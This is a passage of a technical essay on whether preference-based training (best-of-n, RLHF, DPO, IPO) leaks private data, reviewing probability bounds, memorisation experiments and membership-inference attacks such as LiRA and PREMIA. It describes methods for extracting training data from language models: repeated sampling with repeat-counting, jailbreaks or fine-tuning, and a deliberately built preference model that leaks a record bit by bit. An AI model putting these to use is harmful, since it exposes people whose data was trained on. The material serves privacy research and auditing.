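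Take a ten-digit number that the starting model knows nothing about and would print with a probability of $10^{-10}$.

| Method | Largest possible increase | Cap on the probability of printing the number |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, $n=16$ | 16 times | $1.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| Reinforcement learning, $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ | $e^{10}$, about 22,000 times | About $2.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Reinforcement learning, $R=5$, $\beta=0.1$ | $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$ times | None, because the result exceeds 1 |

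For this number, the reinforcement learning cap becomes useless once $R/\beta$ reaches 23. Preference model training doesn't keep $R$ small, since the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. Rafailov and colleagues mention the common practice of shifting scores to average zero, but this doesn't change their range, so a company that wants the cap has to clip the scores itself.

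The cap is often higher than necessary, because $Z(x)$ is usually well above 1. If the starting model's answers have an average score of $\bar r$, then $Z(x)$ is at least $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, and the largest possible increase drops to $e^{(R-\bar r)/\beta}$. With $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and an average score of 0.5, the number's probability rises by a factor of at most 148, to at most $1.5\times10^{-8}$.

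Best-of-n and the KL-regularised optimum can produce nearly the same answers. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the divergence per token between them shrinks to zero as answers get longer. The proof assumes that each step of the text depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, that scores add up step by step, and that $n$ grows exponentially with length. The paper also describes a one-step case in which the two distributions match exactly. Scores there have no lower limit, so $e^{R/\beta}$ gives no cap, but no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely. A high $R/\beta$ therefore means that this bound gives no guarantee against a leak, though a leak may still be very unlikely.

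Actual training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the KL divergence that engineers monitor is a poor substitute for the cap. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.8. A policy with the same divergence on some prompt could print the ten-digit number about 9% of the time if its answers were otherwise unchanged. The divergence is an average over all the policy's answers, so greatly raising the probability of one rare answer adds only modestly to the total. Engineers usually average it over prompts too, so the change on a single prompt can be even larger.

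### When the caps don't help

Each cap is a multiple of the probability that the starting model would produce the text. If an earlier round of imitation taught that model to complete Dana's number one time in a hundred, best-of-16 can raise the rate to 15%, and the reinforcement learning cap with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ sets no effective limit. The ranking argument therefore covers only personal text that enters at the ranking stage. Text memorised earlier can persist: Pappu and colleagues found that most of the examples their code models had memorised in supervised fine-tuning remained memorised after reinforcement learning.

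The caps give equally little protection to facts that are easy to guess. When asked which condition Dana has, a starting model might output "epilepsy" 1% of the time because epilepsy is common. A preference model that had stored the right answer could raise that to 15% with best-of-16. The caps work best for long strings of random characters.

Repeated rounds of training multiply the caps. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n answers, and a company can start another round from the resulting model. Even if each new model reproduces the selected answers' probabilities perfectly, the best-of-16 cap for the ten-digit number rises from $1.6\times10^{-9}$ after one round to 0.43 after eight, and a ninth round removes it. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, reinforcement learning removes the cap in three rounds. If the company keeps penalising distance from the original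 model and keeps the scores in the same range, the cap on the optimum stays at $e^{R/\beta}$ in every round.

An attacker can also ask many times. If each answer has a probability of $2.2\times10^{-6}$ of containing the number, a million requests would produce it at least once with a probability of 89%. At best-of-16's cap, that probability would be 0.16%. The attacker still has to recognise the right number among the random ones, but can do so by counting repeats. At the higher probability, the right number would appear about 11 times in five million answers, and hardly any other number would appear more than twice.

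An attacker who can see the policy's probabilities may not need to wait for it to print the number, because the caps limit how often the policy prints a secret but still allow it to rank the secret above every alternative. The exposure score from *The Secret Sharer* depends on a secret's rank among the candidates. A 22,000-fold increase in the number's probability would rank it first and give it the maximum exposure of 33.2. Even a 16-fold increase would be enough if all the other candidates stayed equally likely.

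### Near access-freeness

Copyright researchers have studied a guarantee of the same form. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model $p$ with a "safe" model that trained without access to a protected text $C$. In the strict version of their definition, $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected text, no output is more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the safe model. For any set of outputs $E$, such as everything that closely resembles $C$, this gives

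$$p(E\mid x) \;\le\; 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)$$

If the starting model wasn't trained on Dana's chat, it is "safe" with respect to that chat, even if the preference model was trained on it. Best-of-16 then meets the definition with $k=4$, since $2^4=16$. The KL-regularised optimum with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ meets it with $k$ of about 14.4. Using rankings can therefore offer a guarantee that researchers designed for a closely related problem, without a special training algorithm.

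Vyas and colleagues also give a looser definition based on the average KL divergence. It yields a similar limit only when the log-ratio between the two models is close to its average with high probability. A policy that prints Dana's number in 9% of its answers and otherwise behaves normally does not meet that condition.

They say their method doesn't address privacy. A few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but can seriously breach privacy, and a diagnosis is private however someone words it. The definition also covers only a model's outputs, so a model could satisfy it while its parameters contained the whole training set, which would violate differential privacy.

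Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the guarantee doesn't hold across repeated questions. For any positive $k$, some training algorithm produces a model that satisfies the definition but still lets a user recover the entire training set with probability above 99%. Each answer leaks up to $k$ bits, and the number of questions needed grows polynomially with the length of the data and $1/k$.

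Best-of-2 could leak in the same way. Suppose a preference model had stored Dana's record as a string of zeros and ones. When a user asked for poem number 37, the model would give higher scores to poems with an even number of words if the 37th digit were 1, and to poems with an odd number if it were 0. Choosing between two samples, the system would return the higher-scoring kind about three times in four. An attacker could reconstruct the record by asking for each poem many times, even though every poem looked harmless and none was more than twice as likely as it would be with a single sample.

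Someone would have to build such a preference model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. But given the proof, a company can't promise that a cap on each answer will protect privacy against a user who can ask unlimited questions. That guarantee normally requires adding noise during training.

### Why direct preference training escapes the argument

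DPO uses the same choices as RLHF, so one might expect the one-bit argument to cover it too. The gradient of its loss shows otherwise. With $h_\theta$ again standing for the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

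The term with $y_w$ is the update that imitation would make on draft B, multiplied by a weight. The choice still supplies only one bit, which determines which draft the update pushes up. The text of the drafts determines the direction of the update, token by token, and the update changes the policy directly. A policy-gradient update contains a similar term, but for an answer the policy has just written, so training can reinforce the number only if the policy happens to generate it. DPO trains the policy on the recorded number in every pass through the data.

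The weight makes DPO gentler than imitation in some respects. At the start of training $h_\theta$ is zero for both drafts, so with $\beta=0.1$ the push on draft B is a twentieth of what imitation would apply at the same learning rate. This push fades as the policy learns to separate the drafts, whereas imitation keeps pushing until the recorded tokens are nearly certain. Dana's number appears in both drafts, and DPO makes it more likely in one and less likely in the other. The effects don't cancel exactly, because different text precedes the number in each. If a support bot had put a customer's address only in the chosen answer, nothing in the rejected answer would offset it.

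The $e^{R/\beta}$ cap doesn't limit leakage under DPO either, because DPO has no separate score for the company to clip. Instead, $\beta h_\theta$ plays the role of the score, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the drafts grows.

### When the chosen text becomes less likely

The loss depends only on that gap, so DPO can reduce the loss while making both drafts less likely. Suppose the log-probability of draft B falls from −40 to −50 and that of draft A from −42 to −70. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.15, even though the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write draft B.

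Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained three models with DPO on single prompts with one-word answers, and in every run the probability of the preferred word fell at some point, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, with much of it moving to variants such as "yes". Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected answers also became less likely on test data.

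Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly. Dana's drafts differ mainly in how they describe her reason, so they could well be such a pair. If so, displacement might make the policy less likely to repeat draft B word for word than the imitation term alone would suggest.

This protection is unreliable, though, because the lost probability has to go to other text, which may be the same email with a different greeting and the same phone number. A large fall is also a trace, because an attacker who compares the policy with its reference model can see that the probabilities of both drafts have changed. Displacement can also undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used direct preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A company that uses preference pairs to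 teach a chatbot to withhold personal details could have the same problem.

Some developers counter displacement by adding a supervised term to the loss to keep the chosen answers likely. In Dana's case, that term again trains the model to imitate draft B, including her number.

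## Experiments on repeated text

In theory, a preference model's scores should carry very little of anyone's text into the policy. Pappu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google tested this directly in a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They put the same examples through imitation and through ranking, then checked what the finished models repeated. The study used code completion, where an assistant suggests the next piece of a program. The data resemble chat feedback because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing, which gives the company a text and a verdict on it.

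### A dataset with planted details

The team had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks such as hashing a password. Each program had to use "legitimate_crypto", a library the team invented so that no model's pre-training data could include such code. The prompt is the code before and after a gap in each program, and the answer is the missing code.

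Of the programs, 2,992 contained a line that opened a file. In 1,489 of these, the team replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that look like personal data, such as "/MyDownloads/MedicalRecords/ChristopherGarcia", and labelled the program good. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs. The team left the paths in the other 1,503 programs unchanged and labelled those programs bad. These labels teach the preference model to reward personal-looking paths, which makes the paths more likely to leak than they would be in most real data.

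The remaining 3,562 programs test whether a model repeats an ordinary passage of its training data. Their answers start at a randomly chosen line, contain nothing personal and are all labeled "good".

The policy was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. The preference model had 220 million parameters and learned from single answers labelled good or bad rather than pairs of answers. For reinforcement learning, the team used a variant of REINFORCE with a KL penalty. REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient method than PPO.

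For the main comparison, the team trained one model to imitate a mixture of public code and the synthetic programs, and trained a preference model on the same mixture. They then used reinforcement learning against that preference model to train a policy that had never seen the synthetic programs. The policy received the synthetic prompts but not the answers, so it could learn the answers only through the preference model's scores.

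### What counts as memorised

The formal name for the study's comparison with a control model is counterfactual memorisation. For an example with prompt $x_p$ and answer $x_t$, let $f_1$ be the trained model and $f_2$ a control that trained on the same data minus that example. Let $d$ be the normalised edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The example counts as memorised if

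$$d\big(f_1(x_p),\,x_t\big)\le 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(f_2(x_p),\,x_t\big)> 0.1$$

Each model writes 64 tokens by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The test compares this output with the first 64 tokens of the answer, or with the whole answer if it is shorter. Models often keep writing after reproducing a line, so the test slides a window the length of the answer along the output and keeps the best match. In one example from Pappu and colleagues, a model reproduced the target line perfectly and then added several more lines. The plain edit distance was 0.82, while the sliding-window distance was 0.

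The team also dropped answers shorter than ten tokens, which a model could guess, and answers that closely resembled part of the prompt, which it could copy. The results therefore apply to details that the prompt doesn't reveal, like the codes in OpenAI's redacted emails.

A strict version of the test would need a new control model for every example. To save computing, the team used a single control that had trained on public code and on none of the 6,554 programs. This makes the test less exact, because a model trained on thousands of "legitimate_crypto" programs learns the conventions of the invented library and may use them to complete a line correctly without having memorised that particular program. The control couldn't learn those conventions, so some of the "memorised" passages may reflect skill with the library. The team assigned the file paths at random, so they don't have this problem.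 A model that had learned all 100 paths but not which program each belonged to would be right about one time in a hundred.

### Imitation against ranking

| How the synthetic programs entered training | Passages memorised | Personal-looking paths repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Preference model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
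| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Ranking reduced memorised passages by a factor of about 20 and eliminated the file paths. Even the 0.9% may overstate the leak, because any two models will disagree on some lines by luck, and the test counts a disagreement as memorisation when it favours the trained model. Counting the lines that only the control completed correctly would give an estimate of how often this happens, but the paper does not report this count.

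If the team tested all 1,489 programs with invented paths, finding no leaks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, which would be 2,000 people among a million chats. The result also comes from a single training run.

The preference model had learned from the file paths. It scored programs with personal-looking paths well above the others, whereas a preference model trained only on public code scored the two groups about the same. But it could have learned to favor personal-looking paths in general without storing any particular one, and the study didn't check whether it had stored any. So the paths may have stayed out of the policy because the scores couldn't convey them, or because the preference model had never stored them. The difference matters to a company that wants to release its preference model.

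The comparison makes imitation look worse than it would in a real product. According to the paper, the imitation model went through the data 18 times, at learning rates up to 100 times higher than the control's. It solved only 6.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of writing short Python functions, while the control solved 18.3%. A company would probably have stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate, and would have seen less memorisation. A second imitation model, trained on the same schedule with less public code, memorised only about 9% of the passages but still repeated the file paths in 54.8% of completions, so the gap on personal-looking details doesn't depend on a single run.

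### Did the policy learn enough to leak?

The strength of the KL penalty matters because a policy that barely moves from its starting point can't leak anything new. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty to 0.005, the policy collapsed and printed "#", the character that opens a comment in Python, in response to every prompt. Comments make up 40 to 50% of the lines in the programs used for the passage test, and all of those programs were labeled good. The team attributes the collapse to the preference model, which they think had learned to associate comments with high scores.

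That run can't show whether a weak penalty lets memorised text through, because the policy no longer wrote any text. It does illustrate well what scores can pass on, since the policy picked up a habit shared by thousands of examples and nothing specific to any of them.

The team then trained another preference model on the file-path programs alone and repeated the run with the same weak penalty. This time the policy kept writing code, and they found no memorisation even after 177 passes through the prompts. The policy had clearly changed, since its success at filling multi-line gaps fell from 41.5% to 28.2%. This is better evidence than the 0% in the main comparison, because the paper doesn't specify which penalty applied there, and the values in its list of training details (0.0005 and 0.25) don't match the 0.005 in the text. For whole passages, no run combined a weak penalty with a working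 policy.

### Prompts in the reinforcement learning stage

In Dana's case the prompt contains most of the private information, so a company also needs to know whether a model can reproduce prompts reused for reinforcement learning. The team ran this training on the synthetic prompts, using a preference model that had not been trained on the synthetic data. They then gave the policy 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 passes through the data, it did so for fewer than 0.5% of the prompts, even with the weakest penalty. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the share after 14 passes.

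These rates are low, although *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered reinforcement learning prompts verbatim from a released model. Dana's prompt is also riskier than most code because she asks for an answer that repeats her name and number. Filling a gap in a program rarely requires the model to write out secrets from that program, and the filter on copied text would also have removed such cases from the preference data.

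### Direct preference training

IPO did as badly as imitation on whole passages but nearly as well as RLHF on file paths, with 0.6% repeated. That is about nine completions if the team tested every program.

Pappu and colleagues don't explain the split. Part of the answer may lie in IPO's loss. With $h_\theta$ as in the DPO loss, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

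where $\tau$ plays a similar part to $\beta$ in DPO. The loss reaches its minimum when the gap between the two answers equals $1/(2\tau)$, and a wider gap raises it again. If the chosen answer has a personal-looking path and the rejected one an ordinary path, the policy can produce that gap by preferring personal-looking paths in general. It doesn't have to learn which path belongs to which program. The passages have less in common with each other, so a shortcut of this kind may not be available. This is a guess, and it is hard to take further because the paper doesn't describe how the team built the pairs. IPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, and all the passages had the label good.

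The IPO and RLHF runs also differed in more than the training method. The IPO runs used two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, while the RLHF runs used Gemini Nano-1. The IPO control was also different. It was the original Gemma, without further training on code completion, so the IPO figures could include more ordinary skill than the others. The difference between 17.6% and 18.2% is therefore not meaningful. The gap between 18.2% and 0.9% is probably too large to be explained by the different models and controls, and it agrees with the theory.

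The paper concludes that RLHF is safer than direct preference training for sensitive data. The evidence supports this well for whole passages, but for the details that look most like personal information, the measured difference is only 0.6 percentage points. The experiments didn't include DPO, the more widely used method, so these figures apply to it only by analogy.

### What survives from the supervised stage

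Training on rankings can't protect text that the policy has already memorised, and the study measured how much of that text stays memorised after further training. The team started with the imitation model that had memorised 319 passages, about 9% of the total. They trained it with reinforcement learning on other prompts, using a preference model that had not been trained on the synthetic programs, and tried three strengths of KL penalty.

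| KL penalty | Memorised passages that survived | Personal-looking paths repeated | Single-line gaps filled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.5 (strongest) | 43–47% | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| 0.1 | 43–47% | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.005 (weakest) | 43–47% | 12.6% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, memorised examples remain memorised in the majority of cases, but the paper's own figures put the share slightly under half. In one of these cases, the policy still reproduced a line of code exactly after reinforcement learning. The line contains the number 23293746182, which is as arbitrary as a phone number and appears nowhere in the prompt.

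The file paths were harder to remove. Under the strongest penalty the policy repeated them as often as before, and only the weakest penalty made it repeat them much less often. Under the weakest penalty, however, the policy also lost more than half of its ability to fill single-line gaps, so it may have repeated fewer paths largely because it was getting worse at completing code in general. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss to fix an earlier mistake, so it has to keep personal text out of the supervised stage.

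A passage that drops out of the count may still be memorized. The test records only whether the edit distance is above 0.1, so a passage that the policy now reproduces with a few more changes counts as forgotten. Later training can also bring text back. Zhang and Mireshghallah used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-V3.1 on about 1,000 questions about harmless facts, and the share of Enron addresses it could reproduce rose from 15.5% to 37%. The model refused requests exactly as often as before, so a check on refusals would have missed the change. They rewarded answers using an automatic check and applied no KL penalty, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary RLHF.

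In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made memorized Enron addresses easier to recover by fine-tuning models on the models' own guesses, without any real private records. The same small add-on raised recovery from 42% to 63% on a model that had once trained on the addresses, but made no difference on a matched model that had not trained on them. The method worked much less well when no pattern connected names to secrets, so it is probably less of a threat to phone numbers.

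### What a determined attacker could find

Pappu and colleagues set out to measure average behaviour. Their test supplies the exact code surrounding each secret, which an outside attacker would rarely have, but it checks only the answer that greedy decoding gives. Suppose the policy would begin a gap with the right path 30% of the time and with an ordinary path 40% of the time. Greedy decoding would never show the right path, while an attacker who sampled ten answers would very probably see it begin at least once. The exposure score from *The Secret Sharer* would detect this, but the team didn't compute it. A zero under greedy decoding therefore leaves open whether the scores made the policy more likely to produce the paths.

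Attackers can also use jailbreaks or further fine-tuning to extract training data that a chat model normally withholds (*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 2026). Nobody appears to have tried either method on a policy whose preference model was trained on secrets. The theory suggests that there would be little to find, which would be fairly easy to test.

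The tolerance of 0.1 creates a different problem when the secret is a small part of a longer text. A 64-token passage of an email runs to about 250 characters, so about 25 can differ. Dana's name and phone number take up 21. A model could get both wrong and still count as having memorised her email. It could also print both correctly in an email with different wording, and the test would not count it. The file-path test is more useful for personal details because it checks for the detail itself, but it would still miss a policy that described a person in other words.

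### Larger models and chat data

In the appendices, the team repeated parts of the study with a much larger policy, Gemini Pro, and used Gemini Nano-1 as the preference model. They tested preference data from the synthetic programs, from CodeXGLUE (a public collection of coding tasks) and from Anthropic HH (a public set of conversations in which people compared a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness). In the chat experiment, the reinforcement learning prompts came from LIMA, a small curated set of questions and answers. Memorisation of prompts rose slightly with the larger policy but stayed below 1% on the synthetic programs, CodeXGLUE and LIMA. Pappu and colleagues report very little memorisation of preference data on any of the datasets.

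The chat experiment comes closest to testing the proposal for Dana's data, since it uses conversations for the preference model and takes the prompts from elsewhere. Unfortunately, it is also the thinnest part of the study. The preference-data results appear only as scatter plots, without percentages. The study didn't run imitation on the same conversations, so one can't tell how much ranking reduced the repetition of text. If imitation would also have memorised almost nothing from Anthropic HH, the near absence of leaks is weak evidence about ranking. The conversations also had no planted secrets.

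No later study seems to have run the full comparison on chats. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes research on memorisation in the reinforcement learning stages as limited and relies on the Google study for its account of RLHF. A later experiment on code had a similar result but measured something different. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the logic of coding problems and checked whether models still used the original solutions. Models did this more often after supervised fine-tuning than after PPO. But a model can use a familiar solution without having trained on that problem, and the rewards came from running the code, not from a preference model.

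*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) provides some evidence about what preference models themselves remember from real conversations. The study used two datasets in which people from many backgrounds chatted with models and picked the answers they liked. The researchers trained the same preference model on 25 different subsets of the users. For each pair of answers, they compared how confidently the model predicted the person's choice when the pair was in its training data and when it wasn't. This method applies counterfactual memorisation to choices instead of text, and retrains the model instead of using a fixed control.

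Most pairs were easier to predict after training on them, though large differences were rare. For people with at most a secondary education, the preference models in one dataset did much worse on unseen choices than on choices they had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised something about that group through its prompts and preferences. So a preference model can retain information about the people who chose, at least as a group. The experiment doesn't show whether that information reaches a policy, or whether the preference model could reconstruct anyone's words.

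The closest later work on chat training uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to discourage leaks. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) added invented pairs of answers to the Anthropic conversations. In each pair, the rejected answer revealed a made-up identifier and the chosen answer withheld it. They trained two small Gemma models with DPO and then measured how probable each identifier was.

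For the larger model, with two billion parameters, even a modest number of these pairs made each token of an identifier about 80 times less likely, on average, than in a model that had never trained on the identifiers. Yang and colleagues didn't try to extract the identifiers or test RLHF. They also knew where every secret was. In Dana's pair, both drafts contain her number, and the company would have to find it before it could teach the model to withhold it.

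## Attacks that detect whether a record was used

A chatbot can reveal a patient's diagnosis even if it never repeats anyone's text. Suppose Dana wrote her email with a chatbot that her epilepsy clinic offers to patients, and the clinic later trained the chatbot on patients' chats. If her manager can tell that the training data included the email she sent, the manager can infer that she is a patient there, so sending draft B no longer keeps her epilepsy secret.

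The manager has the email but would have to guess Dana's prompt. A relative who shares her computer or someone who bought stolen chat logs might have both. Dataset owners can also use membership tests legitimately, to find out whether a company trained on their data without permission.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

An attack that relies only on the probability a model assigns to a text can easily be wrong, because any good model assigns a high probability to "Thank you for your understanding", whether or not it was trained on the email that contains it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by estimating how the model would behave if it had been trained on the text and how it would behave if it had not. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes how LiRA works on a classifier.

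The attacker trains many "shadow" models on data like the target's, half of them with the record and half without. Each shadow model gives the record's correct label some probability $p$, which the attacker converts to $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The two groups of shadow models produce two curves, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The attacker then measures $\phi$ on the target model and compares the height of the two curves at that value:

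$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi\,;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi\,;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the record scores 2 on average when a model has trained on it and 1 when it hasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If it scores 1.9 on the target model, $\Lambda$ is about 5, so that score is about five times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. The attacker sets the threshold for $\Lambda$ high enough to keep false alarms rare.

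Jebreel and colleagues used 256 shadow models, which would be very expensive to train for a large language model. Pre-training data is also hard to attack, because there is so much of it and the model trains on most texts about once. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA can succeed on pre-trained models but reaches an AUROC of 0.7 only outside typical training conditions. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and companies often train on them several times.

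### From one text to a preference pair

Feng and colleagues, at Amazon, designed a cheaper attack for preference data, called PREMIA. In place of shadow models it uses a single reference model, ideally the one that preference training started from. For one answer, the attacker computes the ratio

$$\rho_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the answer was a winner in the training data, and a low ratio suggests that it was a loser. The score for a pair is $\Delta\rho = \rho_{y_w}-\rho_{y_l}$. The pair should give the attacker more information than either answer alone, because direct preference training pushes their ratios apart.

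However, subtracting the raw ratios can hide this effect. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, DPO made draft B $e^{10}$ times less likely and draft A $e^{28}$ times less likely. Both ratios are almost zero, so their difference is too, and the pair scores about the same as one that training hasn't affected. Yang and colleagues adapted the attack to subtract average log-probabilities per token instead. In this example, the difference would be 18 before averaging, so their version would detect the change.

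LiRA can also be extended to pairs by training shadow models with and without the whole triple of prompt, winner and loser. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at ICLR in 2026, introduces LiRA-J, a version for preference data. The paper reports privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families, and examines how the training method and regularisation affect them.

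A related attack tries to recover which answer a person preferred. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, the attacker knows both answers and guesses that the person preferred the one whose probability rose more during training. The paper compares this attack with a baseline that uses only the original model's probabilities, because people often prefer the answer a model would have predicted anyway. Only success beyond that baseline suggests that the trained model leaks someone's choice.

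### DPO and PPO on the same records

Feng and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) attacked nine models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, using two datasets. One contains Stack Exchange questions with two answers each, where the answer with more votes counts as preferred. The other contains IMDB film reviews, where the more positive text counts as preferred.

These results are for Mistral-7B version 0.1 on Stack Exchange. The figures for version 0.3 are identical in columns that should differ, so they may contain a copying error. An AUROC of 0.93 means the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member 93% of the time.

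| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair | Average preference-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −1.95 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.77 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | −1.04 |

Attacks on the PPO-trained model were close to guessing, even though PPO had clearly changed the model, raising its average score more than DPO did. The other models gave similar results on this dataset, with pair-level AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 to 0.54 after PPO. Both methods used the same records, so a difference in wording between members and non-members can't explain the high DPO figures.

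The supervised model trained on the preferred answers from the same 80,000 records, so its figures measure how well the attack detects imitation. The attack scored 0.55 on pairs from this model, barely higher than on PPO. The large gap is between DPO and the other two methods, so the experiment offers little evidence that ranking hides membership better than imitation. Oddly, the attack on the supervised model did best on rejected answers, which that model never trained on. Learning the preferred answer to a question may have changed how the model scored the rejected one.

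DPO's learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, about nine times PPO's and six times the supervised model's, may account for part of its result. But Yang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO for 100 steps at a hundredth of that rate, and their version of the attack still reached an AUROC of 0.80, so a high learning rate isn't necessary for DPO to leave a detectable trace.

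PREMIA assumes that the attacker has the starting model and can read probabilities from the finished one. Feng and colleagues call this optimistic but realistic for the many organisations that adapt open models, and they present their results as a practical upper bound. An outsider attacking a closed chatbot would normally have neither the starting model nor full access to probabilities. The attacker can, however, use a related model in place of the exact starting model. When the team attacked the seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA using the three-billion-parameter version as the reference, the pair-level AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. Six general-purpose attacks did much worse, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on the Mistral model trained with DPO.

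On the film reviews, records used in DPO were much harder to detect. The pair-level AUROC was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.56 for Mistral and 0.50 for the larger OpenLLaMA. Mistral distinguished the preferred review from the other more than 90% of the time after a fifth of an epoch. DPO's updates shrink once the policy separates the two answers, so an easy task probably leaves less trace of each record in the model. Attacks on PPO also sometimes beat chance on this dataset. For one GPT-2 model, the AUROC for chosen answers was 0.61 after PPO and 0.62 after DPO.

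### Does theory explain the gap?

Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO overfits more than PPO, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new data. They bound how far each method's policy falls short of the best possible one. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the error in the learned scores, $\varepsilon_x$ the error from the limited sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ the error from the limited sample of answers.

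| Method | Largest shortfall on the training pairs | Largest shortfall on new data |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_y$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x$ |
| DPO | $2\varepsilon_r$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x+2\varepsilon_y$ |

The paper states PPO's first bound with $\varepsilon_x$, but its proof gives $\varepsilon_y$. DPO has a better guarantee than PPO on the training pairs but a worse one on new data, which the paper interprets as overfitting. These guarantees are only upper limits, and either method could do much better. The bounds also use the same $\varepsilon_r$ for both methods, although PPO gets its scores from a separate model and DPO doesn't.

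The derivation leaves out the KL term by setting $\beta$ to zero. For PPO, that describes training without a KL penalty. In the actual DPO loss, it would make every pair's loss $\log 2$ whatever the policy did, so the policy would learn nothing. The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.4 for DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.1 for PPO, so the theory describes neither setup.

The next step connects overfitting to membership. For a record $z$, the best possible attack assigns a membership probability of $\sigma(s)$, averaged over what the rest of the training data might be, with

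$$s = \frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}$$

Here $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the model's loss on the record, $T$ reflects the randomness of training, and $\tau(z)$ is roughly the expected loss if the model hadn't trained on the record. Feng and colleagues prove that DPO is at least as exposed as PPO if $\tau$ is the same for every record. In practice $\tau$ varies, because a routine thank-you note has a low loss under any model and an unusual medical question has a high one. LiRA and PREMIA were designed to correct for this variation, which the proof assumes does not exist.

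The paper calls that assumption restrictive and adds a theorem that avoids it. If training on $n$ records stops once the average loss is at most $\varepsilon\alpha$, for chosen constants $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, then

$$s \;\ge\; \log\!\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{n\alpha}\big)^n\Big)-\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{T}$$

This theorem assumes that the losses on different records are independent, although they all come from the same parameters. The proof also assumes that every combination of losses with a low enough average is equally likely. A later revision added the assumption that the overfitting condition still holds once the other training records are known.

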